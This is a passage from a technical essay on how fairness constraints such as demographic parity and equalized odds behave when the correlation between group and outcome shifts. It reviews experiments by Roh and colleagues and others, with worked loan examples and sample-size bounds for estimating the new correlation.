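When parity is only approximate, the minimum sum of errors falls by the size of the gap that remains. At an adversary strength of 5, the minimum is 0.197 − 0.032 = 0.165, far below the 0.295 that the network reached. Closing most of the gap raised the summed error by only 2 points because the network was already making more mistakes than parity requires. Raising the strength to 50 added another 6.5 points and barely narrowed the gap.

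These limits don't apply to equalized odds in the same way, because a perfect classifier satisfies it at any correlation. But Roh and colleagues found in simulations that a higher correlation also worsened the trade-off for equalized odds, presumably because real classifiers are imperfect.

### Why equalized odds survives the shift

Under Asiaee and Aryan's assumption, each group's true and false positive rates stay the same when the base rates change. If these rates were equal across the two groups before the change, they remain equal afterwards, without any adjustment or knowledge of c.

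Asiaee and Aryan illustrated this with simulated data. They trained on two groups with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, then tested on pairs of base rates ranging from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The violation of equalized odds stayed at about 0.03, while the gap in approval rates ranged from near zero to more than 0.2, in line with the formula. Because the simulated data were built to satisfy the assumption, the results confirm the algebra but don't show how often real data behave this way.

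The same reasoning applies to a bank that resamples its data to the wrong c and then enforces equalized odds. Resampling does not change the features within each cell, so a model that satisfies equalized odds on the resampled data also satisfies it on the real applicants. The wrong value can still reduce accuracy, because many models satisfy equalized odds and the value affects which one training selects.

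The choice of measure can hide this stability. If the groups' true positive rates differ by 10 points, the largest deviation is 0.068 in the bank's training data but 0.061 among its new applicants, because group A's share of the repayers has fallen. An auditor who tracked only the largest deviation would record an improvement, even though the model treats everyone as before.

Under equalized odds, the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, but the approval rates still differ by J · c_true, or 0.140 for the bank. The last row of the earlier table has the same gap because a bank that wants demographic parity and wrongly assumes that c is zero ends up with equalized odds. When J is the same in both groups, reaching parity under that assumption requires equal false positive rates, and therefore equal true positive rates.

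Nor can a useful model come close to satisfying both definitions when c is large. Roh and colleagues proved that if the groups' approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by at most ε, then

|c| · |J| ≤ 2ε.

The approval gap is J · c plus a weighted average of the differences in true and false positive rates. The gap and the average are each at most ε, so J · c is at most 2ε. For the bank's applicants, J is 0.65, so at least one of the three differences (in approval rate, true positive rate or false positive rate) must be 7 points or more. At the training value of c, the minimum would be nearly 12 points.

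### Why demographic parity generally does not

A fixed classifier can satisfy demographic parity under one set of base rates and then under another only if the changes cancel out. Asiaee and Aryan's proof takes a few lines. Parity at the old base rates means

FPR_A + π_A · J_A = FPR_B + π_B · J_B,

and parity at the new ones, π′_A and π′_B, means

FPR_A + π′_A · J_A = FPR_B + π′_B · J_B.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

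(π′_A − π_A) · J_A = (π′_B − π_B) · J_B.

A useless classifier meets this condition because J is zero in both groups. If only one group's base rate changed, a classifier that is useless in just that group also meets it, though the theorem's published list of exceptions omits this case. Otherwise, the changes in the two base rates must be in exactly the right proportion. When J is the same in both groups, both base rates must change by the same number of points, which leaves c unchanged.

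An informal remark in the same paper suggests that parity also holds when both base rates change by the same ratio, but this does not follow from the theorem. If base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 both halve, they fall by 30 and 15 points. With a J of 0.65 in both groups, a classifier that started at parity would then have a gap of almost 10 points.

A pure correlation shift, which leaves group sizes and the overall positive rate fixed, always breaks parity if the classifier is better than chance in both groups. One group's base rate must rise when the other's falls, so the two sides of the condition have opposite signs and cannot be equal. The bank can restore parity only by changing the classifier or its thresholds.

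Predictive parity, a third definition, requires that approved applicants repay equally often in every group. The share of approved applicants who repay also drifts. In the example, it was 96% in group A and 60% in group B in the training data, but is 95% and 68% among the new applicants. This drift is harder to predict than the drift in approval rates because the share that repays is a nonlinear function of the base rate.

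### Bounds for a shift of limited size

A bank may know roughly how far the base rates could move without knowing in which direction. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived a worst case for this situation. What they call label shift is the shift that Asiaee and Aryan study, in which each group's base rate can change separately. For two groups,

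new gap ≤ old gap + |change in π_A| · |J_A| + |change in π_B| · |J_B|.

For the bank's uncorrected baseline, the old gap is zero and each base rate moves by 0.072, so the bound is 2 · 0.072 · 0.65 = 0.094. This equals the actual gap because the base rates move in opposite directions. If both had risen by 10 points, the bound would have been 0.13 and the actual gap zero. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where people become qualified or unqualified depending on which benefits them more. The bound was close when the groups' approval rates moved apart and too high when they moved together.

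They also compared the bound with census data on about 1.6 million Americans. They trained classifiers on one state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to the same state's 2018 data. A statistical test suggested that incomes had shifted far more than the features, so label shift was a reasonable approximation. The bound overestimated the change in the gap between men and women but stayed within the same order of magnitude. It is therefore useful for ruling out very large harm but too coarse to choose between two assumed values of c.

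Chen and colleagues point out that the bound grows with J, so the guarantee is weaker for more accurate classifiers and strongest for one that decides at random.

### When enforcing fairness raises accuracy

An outdated correlation can also reduce accuracy. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) shows when training with a fairness constraint makes a model more accurate in a target population that differs from the training data.

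In the simplest case, fairness means equal error rates for both groups, and only the groups' relative sizes differ between the training data and the target population. Suppose an ordinary model misclassifies 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while a fair model misclassifies 16% of each. The fair model is more accurate overall if the majority makes up less than 70% of the target population, and less accurate above that. In general, the threshold is the minority's error rate under the ordinary model minus the fair model's error rate, divided by the difference between the two groups' error rates under the ordinary model. A bank whose training data underrepresent a group only slightly will probably lose accuracy by enforcing fairness.

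Their result for equalized odds is more relevant to correlation shifts. Training under the constraint finds the best model for the target population if three conditions hold:

- within each group and outcome, every model has the same error rate in both populations
- the best model for the target population itself satisfies equalized odds
- the overall rate of positive outcomes is the same in both.

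The mix of groups within each outcome may then differ by any amount between the training and target data. If a model's error rates don't depend on the group, its overall error depends only on how many people repay. Models with equalized odds therefore rank in the same order on the training data as they would on the target data.

The bank's shift from 0.36 to 0.216 leaves the overall repayment rate at 50%, so it meets the third condition. If the other two hold, a bank that wants equalized odds doesn't need to estimate c. But the second condition is strict. The features must predict repayment in such a way that the best model happens to make the same errors in both groups, and the bank can't check this without outcomes from the new population.

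Maity and colleagues also give the exact condition for recovery, which is slightly less strict. They split the bias in the training data into a part that the constraint removes, however large, and a remainder that must be too small to change which model is best. If the remainder is larger, enforcing fairness can reduce accuracy even when the best model for the target population is fair. For example, if almost everyone in the training data defaulted, rejecting every applicant satisfies equalized odds and may be the most accurate fair choice on those data, but it would be wrong about most applicants in a population where most people repay.

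Their experiments support the theory but provide little evidence about changes in c. In the simulation, both groups have a base rate of 50% in both populations, so c is always zero and only the group sizes differ. They also trained models on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, with four groups defined by sex and race, and made the groups equally large in the target data. On the target data, the model with equalized odds was 65.2% accurate, compared with 63.4% for the baseline. On test data like the training data, the baseline was slightly more accurate, at 66.8% compared with 66.0%.

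Demographic parity has no comparable guarantee. When base rates differ and the features predict the outcome well, the best model for the target population violates parity, so training with a parity constraint can't produce it.

### Where the derivation fails

The rule that the gap equals J times the error in c relies on J being equal in both groups, parity being exact at the assumed value, and the distribution of features given outcome and group staying the same. Real models will meet none of these conditions perfectly, and some departures matter much more than others.

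A difference in J between the groups is often harmless. For a classifier that is fair at the assumed base rates, the true gap is J_A times the error in group A's base rate minus J_B times the error in group B's. If the bank has the group sizes and the overall repayment rate right, this equals the error in c times a weighted average of J_A and J_B. With equal groups and a J of 0.7 in group A and 0.5 in group B, the uncorrected baseline has a gap of −0.6 · 0.144, or −0.086. The break-even rule still holds as long as the weighted average is the same before and after the correction. An error in the overall repayment rate does matter, because it adds a term that doesn't depend on the error in c. With the same values of J, if both base rates are 10 points higher than assumed, the gap changes by 2 points even though c is right.

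In-processing algorithms rarely close the gap between groups completely, and the gap they leave can move the break-even point a long way. Suppose the bank's algorithm leaves group A with 3 points more approvals on whatever data it trains on. This offsets part of the baseline's error, shrinking its gap from −0.094 to −0.064, but it adds to the error from assuming a low value. At an assumed value of 0.036, the gap grows from 0.117 to 0.147. The lowest useful value of c more than doubles, from 0.072 to 0.164, or 46% of the training value. The best value to assume becomes 0.262 instead of the true value, because it compensates for the algorithm's leftover bias. A leftover of 3 points in group B's favour would have the opposite effect, and even an assumed value of zero would then beat the baseline. The 20% in the simple rule is therefore a rough guide for any particular algorithm.

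Changes in the features given outcome and group are more serious, because the approval-rate formula then no longer holds. If a recession lowers the incomes of people in group A who still repay, the model will approve fewer of them. A fall of 5 points in group A's true positive rate lowers its approval rate by 0.608 · 5, or about 3 points, even if the bank knows c exactly. Equalized odds no longer offers protection either, because the groups' true positive rates now differ.

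Chen and colleagues offer a separate bound for covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but people with the same features and group remain equally likely to repay. The bound depends on how unevenly the old feature values are weighted in the new population, and is widest for groups with approval rates near 50%. At that rate, weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 allow each group's approval rate to move by 10 points, which is more than the entire gap of the uncorrected baseline. When base rates and features change together, as they would in a recession, adding the two bounds doesn't give a valid bound without information about the population in between.

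## Controlled experiments with a right and a wrong value

Under the break-even rule, the lowest useful assumption for the bank is 20% of the training value, or a little higher if the correction also makes the model more accurate. The most direct test of that figure is by Roh and colleagues, who presented their method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They gave the method the right value of c, then a series of wrong ones, and measured the disparity on test data whose c they had set.

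### The set-up

Every classifier in these experiments is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a person's features and converts it into a probability. Roh and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They used 2,000 artificial records for training and another 1,000 for testing. They also used 5,278 real records from COMPAS and 43,131 from the Adult census data, with men and women as the groups in both, and set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing.

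Each person in the artificial data has two features. People with positive outcomes cluster around the point (2, 2) and people with negative outcomes around (−2, −2), and the clusters overlap considerably. To assign a group, the researchers rotate the person's point by 45 degrees around the origin and calculate the probability of a positive outcome at the new position. They use that probability as the person's chance of belonging to group A. The angle determines how strongly group and outcome are correlated, and at 45 degrees c is 0.3591.

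For most tests, the researchers then changed c in the test data by resampling within each combination of group and outcome. This changes the number of defaulters in group A, for example, but not their mix of features. The gap formula assumes that this mix stays the same, so these experiments test the formula fairly but are easy for the method. A second, harder kind of test set keeps everyone's features and outcomes but reassigns the groups using a different angle, so the mix of features among group A's defaulters also changes.

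### Results with the right value

In the main comparison, the true c is half the training value. The table gives the demographic parity disparity, measured as the largest deviation, for three versions of each in-processing algorithm. One is trained on the unmodified data, one on data resampled to match the true c, and one on data reweighed to make c zero.

| Data | Algorithm | Uncorrected (100%) | Right value (50%) | Reweighed (0%) |
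|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Fairness Constraints | .038 ± .013 | .034 ± .004 | .079 ± .003 |
| Synthetic | Adversarial Debiasing | .032 ± .011 | .017 ± .006 | .087 ± .006 |
| Synthetic | FairBatch | .048 ± .000 | .003 ± .001 | .055 ± .003 |
| COMPAS | Fairness Constraints | .050 ± .021 | .037 ± .021 | .068 ± .039 |
| COMPAS | Adversarial Debiasing | .054 ± .015 | .045 ± .008 | .092 ± .022 |
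| COMPAS | FairBatch | .038 ± .013 | .027 ± .001 | .094 ± .016 |
| Adult | Fairness Constraints | .021 ± .004 | .005 ± .002 | .020 ± .006 |
| Adult | Adversarial Debiasing | .007 ± .004 | .007 ± .003 | .025 ± .007 |
| Adult | FairBatch | .017 ± .001 | .008 ± .003 | .020 ± .005 |

With the right value, disparity fell in eight of the nine comparisons and stayed the same in the other. FairBatch had the best result, reducing disparity on the artificial data from .048 to .003. If the groups are equal in size, the gap in their rates of positive predictions fell from 9.6 percentage points to 0.6. FairBatch did no better when the researchers trained it directly on the test population.

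Most of the other gains are modest. Only three of the eight are larger than the sum of the two ± figures: FairBatch on the artificial data, and Fairness Constraints and FairBatch on Adult. No gain on COMPAS is that large. The ± figures may leave out some uncertainty, because they come from repeating the experiment with different seeds. In an artificial test set of about 1,000 people, chance differences in who is sampled can easily move the largest deviation by 0.01, so .003 is best read as "close to zero".

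The shift doesn't account for all of the disparity in the uncorrected column either, and a better value of c can't remove the part that the algorithm leaves without a shift. *FairBatch* (2020), in which the same four researchers introduced the algorithm, reports a disparity of .036 on COMPAS and .010 on Adult with no shift. The details of the two set-ups may differ, but .036 is almost the same as the .038 in the table. In the 2023 experiments, FairBatch still left a disparity of .012 on COMPAS when the researchers trained it on the test population.

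Accuracy mostly rose or stayed about the same. With FairBatch, it rose from 82.1% to 83.6% on the artificial data and barely changed on COMPAS (64.7% to 64.8%) or Adult (82.5% to 82.4%). With Fairness Constraints, it rose by 1.5 points on Adult.

The correction also worked on the harder test set, in which the researchers had reassigned the groups. Using the right value reduced disparity from .040 to .005 with Fairness Constraints, from .048 to .005 with Adversarial Debiasing and from .051 to .015 with FairBatch. So the method doesn't seem to need features that stay exactly the same within each group and outcome, at least for a change of this kind.

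Matching c still does not make the training data identical to the test data. Roh and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the two on the artificial data. Even with no shift it was 0.44, because any two samples differ. The correction reduced the distance from 0.68 to 0.60 with a true value of 50%, and from 0.80 to 0.63 with a true value of 10%, which removed a third to a half of the distance the shift had added. The optional step, which allows unequal weights within a cell, made little difference to fairness. It lowered disparity from .034 to .027 with Fairness Constraints and from .017 to .014 with Adversarial Debiasing, but raised it from .003 to .010 with FairBatch.

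The researchers also set each algorithm to satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together, and reported the larger disparity. For FairBatch, the right value reduced this disparity from .091 to .058 on the artificial data, from .187 to .130 on COMPAS and from .049 to .037 on Adult. None of these results is close to zero. On the artificial data, c is 0.18 and the separation J is about 0.7, so the limit from the previous section implies that at least one of the disparities must be 0.03 or more.

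### True values from 10% to 150%

Roh and colleagues next varied the true value in the artificial data, again giving the method the exact value. Uncorrected FairBatch had a high disparity when the test data differed most from the training data. At a true value of 10%, its disparity was .108, and the correction reduced it to .003.

The gap formula can account for a disparity of that size. The uncorrected model's error in c is 0.323, so a separation of 0.67, close to the 0.65 in the bank example, would give a gap of 0.216 and a largest deviation of 0.108. At a true value of 50%, the same separation would give a largest deviation of 0.060. The measured figure was 0.048, and the difference is about what chance would produce in a test set of this size.

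Above 100%, the groups differ more in the test data than they did in training, and the uncorrected algorithm does too little to close the gap. Roh and colleagues tested values up to 150% (a c of about 0.54) and found that FairBatch alone could not reach high fairness there. With the correction, it reached high fairness but lost some accuracy, as expected, because parity then requires the model to misclassify more people.

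An outdated correlation can also mislead someone who is tuning a model. Increasing parity normally reduces accuracy, but when the researchers plotted this trade-off for uncorrected FairBatch on the shifted test data, they described the curve as "inversed". Presumably the model was already compensating for too large a difference between the groups, so pushing it further towards parity on the training data made it both less accurate and less fair on the test data.

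### Results with a wrong value

In the tests with deliberate errors, the true c is 60% of the training value. Roh and colleagues entered single values of c from 10% to 70% and ran FairBatch on the resampled data for each one. The main values, in the units of the artificial data, are as follows.

| | Share of training value | c |
|---|---|---|
| Training value (no correction) | 100% | 0.359 |
| Highest assumed value tested | 70% | 0.251 |
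| True value | 60% | 0.215 |
| Fairness improves only above | about 30% | 0.108 |
| Lowest assumed value tested | 10% | 0.036 |

The correction made the model fairer than the uncorrected baseline only above about 30%. One could therefore underestimate c by about 0.108, half its true value, before losing the benefit. Roh and colleagues repeated the experiment on COMPAS and again put the threshold at 30%. The threshold is approximate because they show the results as curves, without a table of disparities for each assumed value.

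Accuracy did not reveal when the assumed value was wrong. On the artificial data it was higher than the baseline's at every assumed value from 10% to 70%, and on COMPAS it was similar or higher. A bank that judged the correction by its accuracy would have approved every version, including those that made its decisions less fair. This happens because a low assumed value implies that the groups hardly differ, so the algorithm gives up little accuracy to make their approval rates equal.

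Ordinary validation wouldn't reveal the error either. Roh and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings by cross-validation on the resampled training data, which have whatever c the user entered. A model trained for a c of 0.036 therefore looks fair, because the validation data also have a c of 0.036. To find the problem, the bank would have to compare the groups' approval rates among its new applicants. It could do this immediately, without waiting to see who repays.

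Roh and colleagues conclude that the method is still beneficial when the estimation error is "within 10%", which is more cautious than their threshold would allow. They don't say whether this means 10% of the true value or 10 points on the scale of the training value, but both are well inside the range that worked. The caution makes sense for overestimates, because the highest value they tried was only 10 points above the true value.

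"Within 10%" isn't safe as a general rule, though. It comes from an experiment in which c had changed a lot, and the break-even error depends on the size of the change. The simple rule gives the following margins for an underestimate.

| True value (share of training value) | Lowest useful assumed value | Room for an underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points |
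| 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 50% | 0% | 50 points |

The 60% row gives 40 points as the largest error that does no harm, but in the experiments the limit was about 30. If the other rows overstate the limit by a similar proportion, an error of 10 points would already do harm at a true value of 90%. Roh and colleagues tried wrong single values at only one true value, so their results can't be used to check this.

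There is less evidence about overestimates. At 100%, the method changes nothing, so the result is the uncorrected baseline. Between 70% and 100%, the formula predicts a benefit that shrinks steadily to zero. Above 100%, the bank would be moving its data away from the true value of c. At 120%, the error in c is 1.5 times the baseline's, and so is the predicted gap if J stays the same. No experiment by Roh and colleagues covers values above 100%. A bank could choose one by mistake if it expected the groups to grow apart and they instead grew closer.

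### Reweighing as a second test

The reweighed column in the earlier table is, in effect, another experiment with a wrong value. Reweighing sets c to zero, and the true value is half the training value, so zero and the training value are equally far from the true value. Under the simple rule, the reweighed model and the baseline should tie. If the reweighed model is also more accurate, it should do somewhat worse than the baseline.

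Reweighing had the higher disparity in eight of the nine comparisons. Two of those eight differences, for Fairness Constraints on COMPAS and FairBatch on Adult, are within the spread across seeds, as is the difference in the one comparison where reweighing had the lower disparity. The other six are larger than the two ± figures combined, though only just for Adversarial Debiasing on COMPAS. On the artificial data, reweighing more than doubled the disparity with two of the three algorithms.

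On the artificial data, FairBatch was 82.1% accurate without a correction, 83.6% with the right value and 85.9% after reweighing. On COMPAS, the accuracies were 64.7%, 64.8% and 65.3%. The most accurate version was the least fair on both datasets, so a bank choosing by accuracy would have picked the version with the worst assumption.

Even so, reweighing followed by a fair algorithm was fairer than no fairness method at all, so assuming a c of zero when the true value was 50% lost only part of the benefit of fair training. Plain logistic regression had a disparity of .173 on the artificial data, .129 on COMPAS and .074 on Adult, each higher than any figure in the table for the same data.

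The results on the test set with reassigned groups are less clear. With Fairness Constraints, reweighing did slightly worse than the baseline (.047 against .040), but it did better with Adversarial Debiasing (.042 against .048) and FairBatch (.036 against .051). The gap formula is less informative here because the features within each group and outcome had changed too.

When the goal was parity and equalized odds together, reweighing was worse than the baseline in five of nine comparisons and better in the other four. On the reassigned groups, it did almost as well as using the right value. With Fairness Constraints, the larger of the two disparities fell from .119 to .053, compared with .052 for the right value. This fits the earlier argument that a bank that seeks parity but assumes c is zero ends up close to equalized odds. Reweighing then still helps with equalized odds, which is half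 of the goal, even though its assumption about the applicants is wrong.

### Why the threshold was 30% and not 20%

Under the simple rule, the correction should help at any assumed value above 20%, but in the experiments it helped only above about 30%. As the previous section explained, this may be because the corrected model is more accurate, or because the algorithm leaves a small gap in favour of group A on whatever data it trains on.

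The accuracy figures support the first. FairBatch gained almost four points of accuracy from reweighing, so its J probably rose too. The threshold would be 28% for a model at the theoretical ceiling.

The reweighing results allow a rough estimate of the leftover gap. Write g for the extra share of group A that the algorithm approves on its own training data. With a true value of 50%, the error in c is 0.18 in either direction, and with equal groups the disparities should be

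uncorrected: (0.18 · J − g) / 2

reweighed: (0.18 · J + g) / 2.

The two measured disparities then add up to 0.18 · J and differ by g. With the right value, only the leftover disparity remains, and it should be g / 2. A third measurement, made with the right value, can check this.

| Algorithm (synthetic data) | Implied J | Implied g | Predicted disparity at the right value | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
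| Fairness Constraints | 0.65 | 0.041 | .021 | .034 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 0.66 | 0.055 | .028 | .017 |
| FairBatch | 0.57 | 0.007 | .004 | .003 |

The prediction is very close for FairBatch. Its leftover is less than one point but still large enough to matter. With a J of 0.57 and a g of 0.007, the lowest useful value at a true value of 60% is 27% of the training value. Accounting for higher accuracy would raise it to 30% or slightly more.

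This is an estimate from a few published averages, and it assumes equal groups and the same J for both versions. Chance alone could also explain the difference between 20% and 30%, because a 10-point step in the assumed value changes the predicted disparity by only about .012, roughly the sampling error in a test set of 1,000 people. The matching threshold on COMPAS makes chance a less likely explanation, but that test set is hardly larger.

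For the other two algorithms, the predictions miss by more than .01, so the leftover gaps they imply shouldn't be taken literally. But if Fairness Constraints did leave a gap of 4 points in group A's favour, its threshold would be about 55%, and a bank using it would have almost no room to underestimate c. Roh and colleagues tested deliberate errors only with FairBatch, so the 30% figure may depend as much on how thoroughly FairBatch closes the gap on its training data as on the resampling method.

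### Adjusting scores under a known shift

In 2026, Asiaee and Aryan also controlled the shift in their experiments, but they let TAP-GPPS estimate the new base rates from unlabelled data instead of entering wrong values. They compared it with a model that had no fairness step. Their results show how far a change in base rates can move a model's approval gap, and whether new thresholds can close it again.

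In the synthetic drift test from the previous section, the researchers used error rates on the old data to calculate the expected gap, which closely matched the measured gap. A bank can therefore forecast the gap before the new outcomes arrive, provided the distribution of features stays the same within each combination of group and outcome.

They then examined one shift in detail, in which two groups with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 swap rates. This reverses the sign of c, a larger change than any Roh and colleagues tried.

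| Model | Accuracy | Approval gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness step | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| New thresholds, no base-rate correction | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| TAP-GPPS (expectation–maximisation) | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Thresholds tuned on new outcomes | 81.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 |

The equalized-odds gap here is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates. It rose fivefold when the thresholds enforced parity, so the model no longer treated repayers alike in both groups, or defaulters alike. The last row shows a benchmark that had access to the true outcomes of some new applicants. It had a slightly larger approval gap and better accuracy.

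Because the algorithm counts actual approvals, thresholds that ignored the change in base rates did almost as well as the full method. The researchers say that the choice of thresholds matters more than the correction for demographic parity. The low gaps are therefore not evidence that the base-rate estimates were good, and using deliberately wrong base rates would probably have changed the gap little. The algorithm does need to count enough people; the gap fell below 0.05 at roughly 500 new applicants per group.

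Asiaee and Aryan resampled the Adult data to give men and women three pairs of base rates, keeping the distribution of features within each group and outcome unchanged.

| Base rates in the test data | Difference | Gap with no fairness step | Gap with TAP-GPPS | Accuracy with TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 82.1% |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 85.0% |
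| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.216 | 0.006 | 80.6% |

These figures are full gaps, whereas Roh and colleagues report the largest deviations. TAP-GPPS almost closed the gap in all three cases. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.0% when the base rates were close together, and from 84.6% to 82.1% in the first case. This fits the general tendency for parity to reduce accuracy more when c is larger.

In the second case, the model without a fairness step had a gap of 14.9 points, although the base rates differed by only 5. Most of that gap must come from different error rates for men and women, which no estimate of c would reveal. The difference in base rates was 20 points larger in the first case than in the second, but the gap was only 4 points larger. If the model were the same in both cases, the formula would imply a separation of about 0.2, which is implausibly low for a model that is right about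 85% of the time. Something other than the base rates probably differed between the cases, so these figures are better as evidence that thresholds can close a gap than as a test of the formula.

### Other models and more groups

All of the evidence about deliberately wrong values comes from logistic regression with two groups. Asiaee and Aryan also trained boosted decision trees and a small neural network, but not with wrong base rates. A more flexible model could behave differently. If it separates repayers from defaulters better, the same error in c produces a larger gap. It could also fit the resampled records so closely that it satisfies parity on the training data through details that don't carry over to new people, which would make the remaining gap hard to predict.

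With more than two groups, a single value of c is not enough. Four groups have three independent differences in base rates, and the bank can overestimate one while underestimating another. When J is the same in every group, the gap in approval rates between any two groups is J times the error in their assumed difference. For example, the bank might assume base rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for three groups when the true rates are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, swapping the last two. With a J of 0.65, the second group's approval rate would be 6.5 points lower than the first group's, and the third group's would be 6.5 points higher, leaving a gap of 13 points between the second and third groups.

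## Correlations that changed outside the laboratory

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose how far c moves and can give a method the exact new value. When a real population changes, someone has to estimate the new value from the available records, and the features usually change too.

### Income records two decades apart

In one such test, Roh and colleagues trained models on the Adult data, from the 1990s, and tested them on ACSIncome, from the 2010s. Ding, Hardt, Miller and Schmidt introduced ACSIncome, which draws on the American Community Survey, in *Retiring Adult* (2021) as a newer alternative to Adult. Both datasets are used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), ACSIncome includes people aged 16 or over who worked at least an hour a week in the previous year and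 had an income of at least $100.

The researchers estimated c from the sex and income of 1,000 people, about 0.07% of the new data. The estimate was 0.140, compared with 0.147 in the full new data. The table shows the disparity as the largest deviation.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Disparity, uncorrected | Disparity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Constraints | 64.6% | 66.5% | .104 ± .015 | .079 ± .011 |
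| Adversarial Debiasing | 63.7% | 63.8% | .137 ± .037 | .051 ± .048 |
| FairBatch | 64.3% | 69.4% | .128 ± .021 | .068 ± .006 |

The result is clearest for FairBatch, whose disparity fell by .060, more than twice the two ± figures combined, and whose accuracy rose by 5 points. For the other two algorithms, the gain is about the same size as the combined spread. FairBatch trained on the new data had a disparity of .044 ± .035, so the correction achieved most of the reduction that training on the new data did, although the wide spread makes this comparison imprecise.

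*FAHT* (2019), a paper on fair decision trees for data streams, puts the difference between men and women in Adult at 19.45 points, close to the figure in Zhao and Gordon's records. Roh and colleagues used slightly fewer records, so their training value of c may differ a little. If it was 0.195, c had fallen to about 75% of that value, and the uncorrected models were off by 0.048. By the break-even rule, any assumed value between 0.099 and 0.195 would have been an improvement. The lower limit is about half the training value, compared with about 30% in the controlled experiments, where the shift was larger.

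But an error of 0.048 can't account for a disparity of 0.128. Under the gap formula, even a perfect classifier (J = 1) would have a gap of only 0.048, and the largest deviation never exceeds the gap. With a J of 0.65 and groups of equal size, the formula gives a largest deviation of about 0.016. Correcting the assumed value from 0.195 to 0.140 should also change the gap by at most 0.055, but FairBatch's disparity fell by 0.060.

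The formula assumes that features keep the same distribution within each group and outcome, and here they probably didn't. Roh and colleagues plotted the features of both datasets with principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few, and found that the distributions differed. They call the shift slight, but FairBatch's accuracy fell from about 82% on test records from Adult to 64% on ACSIncome. Part of that drop must come from the new data being harder to predict, because FairBatch reached only 70.4% even when trained on ACSIncome.

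Inflation probably also increased the share of people earning more than $50,000 by the 2010s. The resampling method lets the overall positive rate change by up to 10 points, but it doesn't estimate the new rate. The test is therefore good evidence that the correction can help when several things change at once, but weaker evidence that it helped by getting c right.

The value of c also depends on whom a dataset includes. *FAHT* used a second, larger census dataset of 299,285 people with the same prediction task, in which the difference between men and women was 7.63 points. That is 12 points lower than in Adult, a larger gap than between Adult and ACSIncome. A bank that compares old and new values of c needs to apply the same inclusion rules to both datasets, or it may correct for a shift that didn't occur.

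### How many new records an estimate needs

Roh and colleagues give a theorem for the number of new records needed to estimate c. The estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if each group contributes at least

n = 2 · ln(4/δ) / ε²

records with known outcomes. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a single group, the chance that the observed base rate is off by ε/2 or more is at most 2 · exp(−nε²/2), and with the n above this equals δ/2. The chance that either group's rate is off by that much is then at most δ. If neither is, their difference is off by less than ε.

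For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, n is 2 · ln(80) / 0.01, or about 876 per group. An error that large would have made the estimate of little use for the income data, where c changed by only 0.048. If the "within 10%" that Roh and colleagues consider safe means 10% of the true value, the permitted error is 0.0147. Because n grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, it rises to about 40,600 per group, or 81,000 records in all.

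Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, because it has to hold for any base rates and any sample size. The ordinary interval from introductory statistics uses the normal approximation and has a margin of

z · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀],

where p₁ and p₀ are the observed base rates, n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes in the sample, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 1.645 for 90%. The result depends on the base rates, so the next table gives a range. The lower figure uses Adult's base rates and the higher one uses 50% in both groups, the least favourable case.

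| Permitted error, 95% confidence | Records per group, Hoeffding | Records per group, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 876 | about 120 to 190 |
| 0.0147 | 40,600 | about 5,600 to 8,900 |

The normal approximation is accurate enough for samples of this size, and a bank using it would need about a fifth of the records or fewer.

The estimate of 0.140 was also somewhat lucky. With 500 people of each sex, the standard error is between 0.025 and 0.032, so an error of 0.007 or less would occur about one time in five. The error would exceed 0.048 about one time in ten, and the correction would then do more harm than good under the break-even rule. Roh and colleagues note that their estimate was close to the true value even with 100 records, but with so few, the error would exceed 0.048 more than half the time.

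### A range that includes the old value

Roh and colleagues do not make clear whether they used a single value of c or a range to produce the ACSIncome results. In the main text, they report the estimate of 0.140 and note that one "can" use its error range as the limits α and β. In the appendix, they say that they did so, with an error range calculated from 1,000 records.

For 1,000 records split evenly between the sexes, the theorem's 90% margin is

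ε = √[(2/500) · ln(40)] = 0.121,

so the range runs from 0.019 to 0.261. It includes the training value of about 0.195. The optimisation should therefore leave the data unchanged, and "corrected" FairBatch should perform like uncorrected FairBatch. Solving the relaxed version of the problem gives the same answer, because the original shares are its best solution too.

A different confidence level wouldn't change this, because even at a confidence of zero, the theorem's margin is 0.074, which puts the upper end of the range at 0.214. An uneven split would widen the range further, because the formula uses the size of the smaller group.

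The normal approximation gives a 90% margin of 0.041 to 0.052, so the upper end of the range would be between 0.181 and 0.192, just below the training value. The method moves c only as far as the end of the range nearest the old data, so it would have lowered c by at most 0.014. Such a small change seems unlikely to have nearly halved FairBatch's disparity.

The results make more sense if the researchers entered 0.140 or a much narrower range than the theorem gives. Either would contradict the appendix, and the published description doesn't make clear what they entered. Someone who follows the appendix with 1,000 records would probably get no correction, while someone who enters the point estimate gets the full correction but has a one-in-ten chance of making things worse. With an estimate of 0.140, the theorem requires about 2,500 records per group for the range to exclude the training value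 at 90% confidence.

### Estimating base rates without outcomes

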